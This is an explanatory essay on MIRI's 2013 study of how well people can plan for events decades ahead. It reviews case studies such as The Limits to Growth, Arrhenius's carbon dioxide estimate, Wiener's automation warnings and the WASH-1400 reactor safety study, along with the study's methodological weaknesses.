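# MIRI's 2013 study of how well people can plan for future decades

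## The question MIRI asked in 2013 and how it chose its evidence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US non-profit that works on risks from advanced artificial intelligence. In June 2013 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to search history for people who had tried to influence events decades ahead, and to find out how well they had done. MIRI was itself trying to do this. Sinick looked at cases until mid-August, and on 4 September Muehlhauser published the first findings as MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013).

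### The choice MIRI had already made

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for its first few years it consisted of one person, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. From 2006 until early 2013 most of its effort went into public outreach, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). It then changed its name, and that April its strategy statement (MIRI 2013) announced that it would do less outreach and put mathematical research on Friendly AI first. Friendly AI was its term for a stably self-improving AI with humane values. A typical research problem is how a program that can rewrite its own code could reliably check that the new version will keep the properties its designers wanted.

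MIRI gave practical reasons. Groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun outreach with a prestige it could not match. Strategic research, meaning work on how the future is likely to unfold and which actions would help, was hard to buy because few people knew enough to contribute, and it seldom interested academics. Mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they cared about AI risk. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, for example, commented on one draft within hours of its posting. Muehlhauser added reasons of his own that October, in a discussion with critics transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He thought that nobody else would make the technical progress, and that some strategic insights would come only from doing Friendly AI research.

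These reasons concern whether MIRI could do the mathematics well and attract able people to it. On the separate question of whether mathematics done in 2013 could still improve an event several decades later, MIRI relied on a general conviction, shared with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that careful research today can improve the odds. In the October discussion, Yudkowsky held out little hope of approaching an arbitrary AI project thirty years later and handing it results that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start, so MIRI's theorems would have to be the right ones and also reach builders who had worked that way.

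Sinick's research came too late to inform the April decision, though it could have given MIRI grounds to revise it. Muehlhauser later listed the research among the work meant to test the institute's assumptions, in the part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) on strategic research. It was a small project. He classed it as an "in-depth" analysis post, and he estimated that a typical post of that kind took between 10 and 60 person-hours.

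### From Aaronson's objection to proposition P

The wording of the question goes back to Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist. His 2013 essay on physics and free will, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, discusses people who expect machines smarter than humans in perhaps 50 to 200 years and who think the greatest problem facing humanity is to make those machines friendly to human concerns. Aaronson asked how anyone should act on that conclusion, even if it was right, when so little was known about AI. He also asked how anyone could be confident that their actions would not make an unfriendly AI more likely.

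Aaronson's essay introduces the objection as a difficulty even for readers who accept the short timescales, so it seems to hold whatever one believes about when AI will arrive. But in his conversation with MIRI, Muehlhauser asked whether he would keep the objection if he shared the probabilities in "When Will AI Be Created?", a forecast MIRI (2013) published on 15 May, and Aaronson said no. If he gave significant weight to AI within a few decades, he said, his views about the most pressing tasks would almost certainly be different.

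Muehlhauser had already written his answer on timing, but he chose to "steel-man" Aaronson's objection by building the strongest version he could before replying. In the email that opened the project, on 15 June 2013, he granted that AI is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of this century and asked how anyone can know what to do about it so far in advance. He acknowledged that this was no longer Aaronson's objection. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) contains the whole correspondence.

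He then stated the claim that would make the objection succeed, and labelled it P. Proposition P holds that anyone who aims an action or policy today at one particular event in the distant future will find it very hard to change that event for the better. Muehlhauser named three ways in which such an action can fail:

- It has no lasting effect. Friendly AI theorems might simply go unread.
- It misses its mark. The theorems might describe a kind of AI that nobody ends up building.
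- It backfires. The work might speed up a developer who cares little about safety.

(Muehlhauser gave only the types; the illustrations are added here.) The first two failures waste the effort, while a backfire leaves the world worse off than if nobody had acted. A serious chance of a backfire can therefore make an action not worth taking even if it might succeed.

If P is true, it counts against targeted interventions, which are actions aimed at one specific future event. Muehlhauser's example was Yudkowsky's mathematical research. P might also count in favour of broad interventions, such as better decision-making institutions or wider habits of careful reasoning, which are meant to help people handle future crises in general. This second inference is weaker because P concerns only targeted action, and evidence that targeted action fails would not show that broad action works. Muehlhauser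 worded this point cautiously, and Sinick's assignment did not include a comparable search for how well broad interventions had worked.

By September the question had become more general. MIRI asked to what degree actions taken now will predictably have positive effects on AI-related events decades away, and which factors predict success and failure in planning for such events. These questions need different evidence, because the first is about something like a success rate and the second is about what separates the attempts that worked from those that did not.

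### How the cases came onto the list

Muehlhauser was interested in abstract arguments for P but more interested in historical data. He wanted to know which past cases resembled the AI case in the relevant ways, and what counterfactual history could add. Nobody can credit a good outcome to the person who aimed at it without some estimate of what would have happened if that person had not acted, and Muehlhauser told Sinick that the project would need such counterfactual estimates. He pointed Sinick to two chapters on the difficulty of making them by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment. Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* was also on the reading list, but Sinick reported on 14 August that he had not read it.

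The two men brainstormed examples of people who predicted the future ten or more years ahead and acted on the prediction. Sinick posted the list on the discussion site Less Wrong in an introduction to the project, *"Can we know what to do about AI?": An Introduction* (2013). The emails show where most of the entries came from.

| Date | Case | How it entered the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Svante Arrhenius's prediction that carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the climate | Paragraph cut from an earlier MIRI paper |
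| About 1935 | Leo Szilard's effort to keep his nuclear chain-reaction patent secret from Germany | Same paragraph |
| 1950–1980 | Efforts to win the Cold War decades later, for example through education | Muehlhauser's list of 28 June |
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener's warnings about intelligent machines | Sinick's reading of a post on ethically concerned scientists |
| 1972 | *The Limits to Growth*, a book on population and resources | Muehlhauser's first email |
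| 1975 | WASH-1400, Norman Rasmussen's study of nuclear reactor safety | Paragraph cut from an earlier MIRI paper |
| 1975 | The Asilomar conference on the safety of recombinant DNA | Muehlhauser's list of 28 June |
| 1978 | China's one-child policy | Muehlhauser's list of 28 June |
| 1980 | A Ford Foundation think tank said to have helped India through its 1991 financial crisis | Muehlhauser's list of 28 June |

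Two undated entries completed the list: deliberate long-term efforts to produce revolutionary technologies, and long-term research on computer security.

The cut paragraph came from a draft of "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which Muehlhauser wrote with Anna Salamon. It was meant to show that people have sometimes reasoned usefully about the future with little data. According to the draft, Szilard foresaw the destructive power of a chain reaction and filed his patent so that it would stay hidden from the Nazis; Arrhenius predicted to within 2°C how much a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet; and Rasmussen anticipated details of the Three Mile Island accident that earlier experts had missed. Muehlhauser and Salamon cut the passage because they had no time to check whether these readings of the events were reasonable.

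Sinick looked briefly at a case before deciding whether to study it further. On 22 June he sent Muehlhauser his first impressions of all three cases from the paragraph within about two hours, and recommended a closer look only at Arrhenius. Three days later he set *The Limits to Growth* aside for a time because he expected to learn more per hour from Arrhenius. On 28 June Muehlhauser listed further candidates for "shallow investigations". This approach saved time, but a case could be dropped on the basis of an encyclopedia article and a first impression.

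To compensate for some of that, MIRI committed before the research began to publishing the entire email exchange with minor editing, as Sinick had done after earlier work on insecticide-treated nets with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Outsiders could then see the first impressions as well as the conclusions. Sinick also asked Less Wrong readers for more cases and background reading, and posted notes on his findings there during July.

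Readers offered dozens of ideas, from Albania's bunkers to the repair of computer systems before the year 2000, and Sinick's replies made his criteria clearer than the original list had. He set aside California's building rules because large earthquakes there have precedents, while the AI case involves an event that has never happened. One reader proposed Constantine's choice of the easily defended Constantinople as his capital, perhaps history's best example of a targeted action with a distant benefit. Sinick doubted that people could learn much about planning for AI from anything so old. His restrictions made the cases more like AI but left him with fewer of them. Another reader objected that a list starting in 1896 leaves out most of the time in which people have thought about the future, and that conclusions drawn from a single period are less robust.

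### Silver on forecasting, and the missing feedback

For background, Sinick read *The Signal and the Noise* by Nate Silver, a statistician known for forecasting US elections, and published his notes as *Some highlights from Nate Silver's "The Signal and the Noise"* (2013). Several of the points concern overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to random quirks in past data that it predicts new data badly. For example, a simple model of how baseball players age did better than an elaborate one that sorted players into classes. Seismologists use the Gutenberg-Richter law, a basic statistical rule, to estimate how often large earthquakes will strike a place from how often smaller ones do. Attempts to improve on the law have generally predicted worse than it does.

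The average of several experts' forecasts beats the typical individual forecast by about 15 to 20 per cent. Weather forecasters similarly run a model from many slightly different starting conditions and average the results. The success of this method led Sinick to think that prediction several decades ahead was more feasible than he had supposed. He told Muehlhauser this in an email on 25 June, though he added that weather forecasters have very good feedback.

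According to Sinick's summary of Silver, people predict better where they can test their hypotheses quickly and repeatedly. A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow learns the answer tomorrow, and can correct a faulty method hundreds of times in a few years. Someone who acts in 2013 on an event expected in 2060 waits 47 years for a single result, and even then may not know whether the action made any difference. Nobody gets enough such results in a lifetime to learn from them. Old cases are the obvious substitute because their results are already known. But with only eleven cases, overfitting is again a danger, since almost any small set of episodes will suggest some pattern.

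Silver also points out, in his chapter on epidemics, that some predictions cancel themselves, as when a warning of an outbreak leads people to prevent it. A reader of the September summary made the same point about MIRI's cases. When people heed a warning and avoid the danger, the forecast can look false afterwards. These may be the most interesting cases for an institute that hopes to avert a disaster.

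### The problem with famous cases

Carl Shulman, a MIRI researcher, made the most damaging criticism of the method. Commenting on *Can we know what to do about AI?*, he pointed out that many of the listed cases are known because of their prescience or impact, so the ratio of successes to failures among them is "almost meaningless". This is a selection effect, in which the way the cases were found distorts what they appear to show. Another reader compared such lists to choosing ten coin flips that came up heads and then marvelling at the run.

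Sinick answered that "meaningless" was too strong, and that he and Muehlhauser were not simply counting successes and failures. Shulman had already allowed that systematic differences between the two groups could be interesting. This is a fair defence for MIRI's question about which factors predict success, because an investigator can learn something from why one famous forecaster went wrong and another did not, though fame may distort that comparison too. The defence is much weaker for proposition P. Calling targeted action *very hard* means that it seldom works, and judging how often it works requires evidence from forgotten attempts as well as remembered ones.

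The emails support the criticism more strongly than Shulman's short comment did. The cut paragraph had listed its three cases specifically as examples of success, and on 18 June Muehlhauser proposed looking for examples that seemed more likely than *The Limits to Growth* to have been successful attempts at influencing an event decades away. Searching for likely successes is a sensible way to find out whether success is possible, but it cannot show how common success is.

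A reader of MIRI's September summary suggested defining a domain in advance and studying every long-term prediction in it, for instance in the first 100 studies that a database returns for a fixed set of keywords. Such a sample would include the failures that nobody remembers. For Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser later looked for evaluations of large collections of forecasts. But most predictions in a database aren't tied to any action. Testing P in the same way would require a list of targeted actions chosen without regard to how they turned out, and an estimate for each of what would have happened otherwise.

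## Three predictions examined closely, June to August 2013

Sinick studied three of the eleven listed cases closely enough for MIRI to publish a judgement on the prediction itself: *The Limits to Growth*, Svante Arrhenius's work on carbon dioxide, and Norbert Wiener's warnings about automation. In two of them, the judgement changed or came into doubt after somebody read the original text.

### *The Limits to Growth*

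*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) reports a study by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sponsored by the Club of Rome, an informal international association of scientists, officials and industrialists. The team used a computer model called World3 to trace how population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another up to 2100. In the "standard run", which assumes that past behaviour continues, growth continues until resources become scarce, and then output and population fall.

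Sinick formed his first view without opening the book. He thought its authors had overlooked substitution, the tendency of users to switch to other materials when one becomes expensive. On 22 June he added that they had been too young: the oldest was about 31, and two of the four had not finished their doctorates. He called the project "a priori doomed to failure" and ended his examination of it. He treated it as a warning for MIRI, whose staff were also young and inexperienced.

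Muehlhauser asked that afternoon whether the analysis was in fact wrong, and whether the authors had overlooked substitution or had reasons to think it wouldn't matter. Without answers, he wrote, he and Sinick had only their prior guesses about how age and prestige affect forecasting. Sinick returned to the case, read most of the book, and reported on 7 July that his impression was now very different.

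His public *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material* explain why. The book's central claim is that society will probably collapse by 2100 if resource use keeps growing exponentially. The book discusses substitution at length, and argues that even unlimited resources would not remove the danger, because exponential growth in resource use would bring exponential growth in pollution. Cleaning up costs more and more as the remaining pollution approaches zero, so society might be unable to keep up, and enough pollution could itself cause a collapse. Sinick concluded that both critics and sympathisers had misrepresented the book, and he was impressed by its careful qualifications.

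Their example of chromium shows why they worried about exponential growth. Let *s* be the number of years that known reserves would last at the current rate of use, and *r* the yearly growth in use. After *T* years, total consumption equals (e^(rT) − 1)/r times the current year's use. Reserves run out when that total reaches *s* years' worth, which gives

T = ln(rs + 1) / r

The world had chromium reserves of about 775 million tonnes and used 1.85 million tonnes a year, so at a constant rate of use they would last about 420 years (*s*). With use growing at 2.6 per cent a year (*r*), *rs* + 1 is 11.92, and its natural logarithm is about 2.48. Dividing that by *r* gives a lifetime, *T*, of about 95 years. Five times the reserves would last 154 years, only 59 years longer.

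This formula leaves out prices, so Meadows and colleagues also described a more detailed model of a single resource, in which rising costs lead people to use less of it and switch to other materials. In this model, chromium mining lasts 125 years, by which time other materials have replaced chromium in 60 per cent of its original uses. Sinick's early complaint about substitution was therefore mistaken.

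The economists' criticism goes further than that complaint. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) reports that William Nordhaus attacked system dynamics, the modelling method behind World3, as a way of producing measurements without data. Other economists objected that the book gave too little weight to markets, in which scarcity raises prices and so rewards anyone who finds an alternative. This objection is partly valid for World3, even though the book discusses substitution. The model treats all non-renewable resources as a single stock, so a shortage of one material cannot push users towards another.

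MIRI published the verdict that the book "does not make significant predictions that turned out to be wrong". This can be tested against the book's calculated reserve lifetimes for other materials, since several of the dates they imply have passed.

| Resource | Years at constant use | Years with growing use | Years with growing use and five times the reserves | End of the larger supply, counted from 1970 |
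|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 16 | 13 | 42 | 2012 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 | 2018 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 22 | 49 | 2019 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 | 2020 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 31 | 55 | 2025 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 | 2124 |

The world still extracts all of these resources. The book calculated each lifetime by assuming that use would keep growing at its then-current rate, but it did not. Oil consumption roughly doubled between 1970 and 2020, whereas growth at the book's 3.9 per cent would have multiplied it by about seven. Because the prediction depended on that assumption, it was not strictly false, but anyone who had planned by the table would have been badly wrong. The book also mentions 7 billion people "expected by the year 2000", when the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

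*The Limits to Growth* predicted that most of the important non-renewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially, regardless of discoveries, new technology, substitution or recycling. This is its boldest claim about resources, and it can't be tested yet. MIRI's verdict on the book is defensible, but mainly because the book's important claims are conditional or concern dates that are still far off. The verdict gives little reason to think that the book's forecasting was good.

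Comparisons of the model with data have not settled the matter. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, tested four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3. The scenario in which society deliberately stabilises itself fitted worst. The two that fitted best were one with twice the resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and one with extraordinary technological progress, which ends in a moderate decline. Herrington explained in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) that for several variables the scenarios separate clearly only after 2020, so data available in 2019 could not show which of the two the world was following.

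Nebel and colleagues instead adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to fit about fifty years of data. This reduced the overall gap between model and data by 18 per cent, and the adjusted model produced a collapse between 2024 and 2030. They warned that the timing of the peak was unreliable, and they saw no turning point yet in industrial production. Some of the fitted values are hard to believe, such as a labour-force participation rate of 102 per cent. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a January 2026 guest post by a writer sympathetic to the model, compared the adjusted curve for industrial output with world vehicle production. The curve implied a significant slump by 2025, but vehicle production did not follow it. Vehicles are only one industry, but the earlier comparisons could not provide this kind of test.

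Critics have long complained that World3 is sensitive to its parameters and starting conditions, and *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) repeats the complaint. In reply, Nebel and colleagues report that growth followed by collapse appeared in all their variations of the parameters. But that pattern may still come from the structure of the equations, which they did not change.

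Vipul Naik, who discussed the book with Sinick, had anticipated the difficulty in June 2013. Models are usually designed to do well in the near term, while their boldest claims are often about the far future. So if a model matches events reasonably well for decades before a predicted turning point, that is weak evidence that it is right about the turning point.

### Arrhenius on carbon dioxide

Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist and physicist, wanted to explain the ice ages. His colleague Arvid Högbom had argued that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air could have varied greatly over geological time, and Arrhenius set out to calculate how large a change would produce an ice age. Crawford (1997), in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*, describes how Arrhenius used an American astronomer's measurements of heat from the moon to work out how strongly carbon dioxide and water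 vapour absorb heat. He then calculated temperatures by latitude and season for several levels of carbon dioxide, and corrected the results for the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. The work required at least 10,000 calculations and took most of 1895.

He found that when carbon dioxide rises by equal multiples, temperature rises by nearly equal steps. The reason is that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation mainly in a few bands. At the centre of a strong band the gas already in the air absorbs almost everything, so additional gas acts mostly at the edges, where absorption is weaker. Each added tonne has less effect than the one before. The relationship is close to a logarithm:

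ΔT = S × log₂(C/C₀)

Here C/C₀ is the new concentration divided by the old one, and *S* is the warming from one doubling. Arrhenius calculated that raising carbon dioxide to 1.5 times its original level would warm the planet by about 3 °C, and that cutting it to two-thirds would cool the planet by the same amount.

Sinick wrote on 22 June that Arrhenius's equation is the one scientists use today. Scientists do still use its logarithmic form, but not his value of *S*, which he put at 5 to 6 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The paragraph that Muehlhauser and Salamon had cut credited Arrhenius with predicting the warming "within 2°C". Against the best estimate, he was 2 to 3 °C too high, so the claim holds only for the bottom of his range. Being within 2 °C is also a loose standard for a quantity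 of about 3 °C, since a guess of 1 °C would have met it. Carbon dioxide has not yet doubled, so the claim is a comparison of an old calculation with newer ones, not with an observed result.

Less Wrong readers raised two further objections. One was that Arrhenius was lucky, because bad data had offset the effects of his simplifications. *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming*, by Anderson, Hawkins and Jones, partly supports this. The instrument used to collect his moon data was accurate only at short wavelengths, which may have led him to overstate absorption and therefore warming. He also left out every climate feedback except water vapour, and they judge that feedbacks on the whole amplify warming, so this omission would have led him to understate it. His answer could have been much further off if both errors had been in the same direction.

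The other objection was that Arrhenius was doing ordinary physics, and that working out how a physical system responds to a change shows little about whether anyone can foresee what societies will do or which technologies they will build. Sinick replied that the case was still a weak argument for the possibility of prediction. But the objection fits the evidence well, since Arrhenius did worst on the social part of the problem. In an 1896 lecture he said that carbon dioxide would take three thousand years to double at the then-current rate of burning. At that pace it would have risen by about 4 per cent by 2025, but it rose by more than 40 per cent, from roughly 295 parts per million to about 425.

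Arrhenius also welcomed the warming, because he expected his descendants to live in a milder climate. Sinick concluded that if people had burned more fuel on Arrhenius's advice, they would have done more harm than good. This is the most useful part of the case for proposition P, because it shows how a sound model of a mechanism could have supported a harmful policy. The harm is hypothetical, because hardly anyone acted on the forecast.

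In the emails, MIRI judged Arrhenius and *The Limits to Growth* by different standards. Arrhenius's estimate of three thousand years was explicitly conditional on burning continuing at the 1896 rate, yet MIRI counted his failure to foresee faster burning against him. Consumption of copper and oil grew more slowly than *The Limits to Growth* had assumed, but MIRI did not count this against the book because its forecast was worded conditionally. Both forecasts were of little use for deciding what to do in advance, because their conditions did not hold.

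### Wiener on automation

Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In the late 1940s he warned that automatic machines would do to routine mental work what the first industrial revolution had done to manual labour. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". Union leaders showed little interest when he first approached them, but in 1949 Walter Reuther, head of the United Automobile Workers, was more receptive. Wiener's efforts did not lead to a coordinated plan.

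Sinick reported on the case in July, in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*. He accepted that more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs to automation in the first wave, beginning in the 1960s. But by his reading, unemployment was around 6 per cent when Wiener wrote and around 7 per cent in later decades, compared with 20 per cent in the Great Depression. A reader pointed instead to the share of men in the labour force, which had fallen from 87.5 per cent in 1950 to about 70 per cent. Sinick answered that men now studied longer and lived longer, that the country was still recovering from a recession, and that many more women were working.

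He thought Wiener had missed how markets adjust, and borrowed an illustration from Yudkowsky. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one. Thirty units of labour then produce ten hot dogs and ten buns. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, some workers can move to making buns, and the same thirty units produce fifteen of each. People have more to eat and nobody needs to stay unemployed.

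Sinick thought Wiener had relied on one argument that seemed strong instead of weighing many weaker ones, and called him a "hedgehog". The term comes from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, which contrasts hedgehogs, who see everything through one big idea, with foxes, who draw on many. Tetlock used the distinction in his research on expert forecasts. Sinick had not read Tetlock's book but knew of the research through Silver, who reports that the better forecasters combine disciplines, rely more on observation than on theory, and change their minds. Sinick told Muehlhauser that Wiener's case supported Tetlock's idea that hedgehogs predict badly. One example could add little support for that idea, and this one did so only if Wiener had in fact been wrong.

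Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had read some of Wiener's own writings, argued that Wiener had not been refuted. Sinick had relied mainly on a later paper about Wiener. In the original, Wiener says that people of average ability or less will have nothing worth selling once the second industrial revolution is *accomplished*. Dai took this to mean machines that can do any job an average person can. If such machines cost less than the lowest wage a person can live on, moving workers from hot dogs to buns no longer helps, because machines can make the buns too. On this reading, Wiener's condition had not been met by 2013, so the unemployment figures could not prove him wrong. If he had expected the change soon, he was wrong about the speed of AI progress and not about economics.

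Sinick agreed that the passages Dai quoted showed less urgency than he had supposed. He still thought Wiener's earlier work concerned narrower machines, since Wiener seemed to expect highly able people to keep their value. The text allows this reading, but the objection to Sinick's test holds either way, because machines in 2013 could not yet replace most ordinary mental work. Language models can now do a good deal of it, so employment figures from 2026 onwards will be a fairer test than any Sinick had.

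Dai also questioned a statement in MIRI's September summary that Wiener did not seem to have changed his views much as evidence came in, and asked which evidence was meant. Sinick replied that he no longer remembered what he had been thinking of and might not have had good reasons. His best guess was that he had relied on a general belief that people seldom seek out other views. Dai pointed out that Wiener's 1960 article on the social consequences of automation no longer mentions unemployment, which is at least compatible with Wiener having changed his mind.

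Sinick then defended a narrower conclusion. He argued that Wiener's warning and the absence of mass unemployment should not count as evidence that nobody can make predictions about AI, because Wiener either reasoned badly or was not wrong. That conclusion holds. But if Wiener was not wrong, the case does not support the diagnosis of hedgehog thinking, which MIRI had published along with the judgement that his concerns "appear naive".

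Wiener's approach to the unions is more directly relevant to proposition P, because he was trying to change an outcome he had predicted. It apparently had no lasting effect, which was the first of the failures Muehlhauser had named. But by Dai's account, the effort consisted only of a few letters to two or three union officials, so its failure is weak evidence about what a determined attempt could have achieved.

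## The undecided cases and the published result, July 2013 to February 2014

Sinick spent much less time on the rest of the list. He judged some cases irrelevant to planning for AI. In others he could not separate the effect of an action from everything else going on at the time, and in one he found no written evidence.

### The reactor safety study

The US Atomic Energy Commission began WASH-1400 in 1972 to estimate how likely a serious accident was at an American nuclear power plant and how much harm it would do. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. A new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the final version in October 1975.

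Reactors of the kind the team studied had run for some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without any fuel melting, so the team had no meltdowns to count and estimated the risk from smaller failures. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and traces it back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had data on pumps and valves, so they could calculate the probability of each path and add up the probabilities of those that end in a melted core. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the total at about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. It put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at roughly a factor of five in either direction.

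Sinick emailed Muehlhauser about the study at 1.35 p.m. on 22 June, 58 minutes after his email on Arrhenius. He noted that the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979, came after only about 500 reactor-years. If accidents occur independently at the stated rate, the chance of at least one in that time is

1 − e^(−500/20,000) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 per cent. This looks bad for the study, but the figure depends on which reactors one counts and how seriously one takes the uncertainty. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) counted more than 400 reactor-years in the United States. A reader of Sinick's public post, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, estimated 1,000 to 1,500 for the whole world.

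| Reactor-years before the accident | Chance of at least one core melt at 1 per 20,000 | Chance at 1 per 4,000, the pessimistic end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 2.5% | 11.8% |
| 1,500 | 7.2% | 31.3% |

A melt this early was therefore surprising if the central estimate was right, but much less so if the true rate was at the edge of the range. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) compared the estimate with the operating record, including reactors abroad and in the US Navy, and concluded that the central figure could be too low by a factor of four at most. The calculated rate also might not apply to Three Mile Island. Bartel's history for the NRC, *WASH-1400* (2016), explains that the study's pressurised-water reactor was a Westinghouse model, while Three Mile Island had a Babcock & Wilcox one with different steam generators.

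Sinick had noticed the difference in design. He wanted to drop the case because many people already worried about reactor safety, the subject was highly specialised, and the study made a huge number of small predictions instead of a few prominent ones. He said that experts soon found major flaws in the study and that it became obsolete. Muehlhauser agreed that afternoon to drop the case.

Sinick's description leaves out later events recorded in the NRC's own history. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the study's methods were good, but that it had understated its uncertainties and that its executive summary had oversold the results. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of that summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who believed it had closed cut back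 the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, whereas WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error mattered more. The study did not predict the exact sequence, but the accident revived interest in its methods, and the NRC now uses them throughout its work.

The result had surprised Rasmussen too. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that regulators were used to thinking of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, and that Rasmussen's own rough estimate in 1973 was about that low. The 1974 draft put the chance at one in 17,000. The Atomic Energy Commission had hoped the study would reassure the public, but it showed the commission's own experts that they had been far too confident.

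Muehlhauser and Salamon had also written, wrongly, that the analysis came before any nuclear accident. In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 600 cables important to safety. The final report includes an estimate of the chance that such a fire would damage a core. Fuel had also partly melted in 1966 at Fermi 1, a breeder reactor near Detroit, though the study did not cover breeders. MIRI's September summary uses "disasters" instead of "accidents", which is easier to defend.

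Sinick was probably right that the case has little bearing on long-range planning, because Rasmussen's team estimated the risk from existing reactors and the accident came four years later. But the case does illustrate one of the failures Muehlhauser had listed, an action without effect. WASH-1400 contained the useful finding before the accident, but the President's Commission found that the NRC had made no systematic use of the report when it reviewed reactor designs.

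### Effects that Sinick could not isolate

Sinick emailed his assessment of China's one-child policy at 3.52 p.m. on 1 July and his assessment of Cold War programmes 16 minutes later. After another 41 minutes, he sent one on scientists who had hidden dangerous discoveries or campaigned against weapons. He judged most of these scientists irrelevant because they faced immediate dangers or lived when so few people did science that one person's secrecy could matter. The gaps between the emails do not show exactly how long he spent reading, but he called his considerations on the one-child policy "very superficial".

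His figures for China show why the case is hard. The average number of births per woman fell from 5.9 in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980, and later to 1.63. More than three-quarters of the fall had happened by 1980, when the policy was at most two years old. Even the remaining fall of one birth per woman does not measure the policy's effect, because birth rates might have kept falling without it or might have risen again.

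Even if the policy's effect on births were known, it would still be unclear whether the policy did good. In its favor, Sinick noted that parents with fewer children had more money to invest, and that China might have struggled to cope with a rapid influx of children. He also noted that officials violated human rights in enforcing the policy, and that parents' preference for sons left many men without prospective wives. He guessed that the policy was bad on balance and recorded it as a targeted intervention whose expected value could have been positive or negative. If that is right, the case gives some support to proposition P, since even a government with enormous power over its citizens could not be confident of improving their future.

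The Cold War entry concerned attempts to win the conflict decades later, such as Muehlhauser's example of mathematics education for Russian children. Sinick found it too hard to connect any such programme with the outcome. He guessed, without gathering evidence, that Cold War spending on education and research had done a great deal of good, though mostly in ways unrelated to the conflict. If he was right, these programmes worked as broad interventions even when their sponsors had a specific aim, which would be relevant to Muehlhauser's suggestion that broad work might be the better choice at long range.

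### A success story without documents

The most promising story on the list came from the development economist Lant Pritchett, in a conversation with GiveWell. The Ford Foundation had set up a think tank in India about ten years before the country's 1991 economic crisis. It introduced Indians to ideas about economic liberalisation but seemed to achieve nothing for a decade. When the crisis came, Pritchett said, most of the people who secured good policies had been influenced by the think tank, and India recovered quickly where other countries had not. He estimated the benefit at trillions of dollars.

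Sinick asked Pritchett for papers on the subject, but Pritchett knew of none. His knowledge came from personal contact with some of the people involved. He suggested a researcher who might know more, but she did not reply to Sinick's email. The story may be true, but the people closest to a success are not the best judges of whether it would have happened without them. Pritchett's account also does not suggest that the foundation foresaw the crisis. Training people in economics so that they can respond well to whatever happens is closer to a broad intervention than a targeted one, so even if the story were confirmed, it would be weak evidence against proposition P.

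### What MIRI published in September

Sinick finished the project on 14 August with four emails in 34 minutes. In the last, he told Muehlhauser that he had now "addressed" every example on the Less Wrong list, though for several he had only reported that he had not looked into them.

The summary MIRI published three weeks later gave verdicts on the three predictions Sinick had examined closely. It classed WASH-1400, Szilard's patent, the Cold War programmes and most of the concerned scientists as unlikely to help. It suggested that the one-child policy and the Ford Foundation story might help after many more hours of research. This was more hopeful than Sinick's email on the one-child policy, in which he expected the evidence to remain unclear however much research anyone did.

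MIRI declined to draw any confident conclusion on its two main questions. It had published early, after only a few cases, to get feedback before continuing. The summary contains no estimate of how often long-range plans succeed and no list of factors that predict success. It does not mention Aaronson or proposition P or recommend any change to MIRI's own plans.

MIRI listed further cases for anyone who wanted to continue:

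- efforts to detect asteroids
- the Green Revolution in agriculture
- the modern history of cryptography
- early attempts to limit climate change
- deliberate long-term work towards breakthroughs such as the transistor
- environmental warnings, including Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*
- Eric Drexler's predictions about nanotechnology

A reader was puzzled that the list had no Soviet five-year plans or peace settlements, whose authors were plainly trying to shape future decades.

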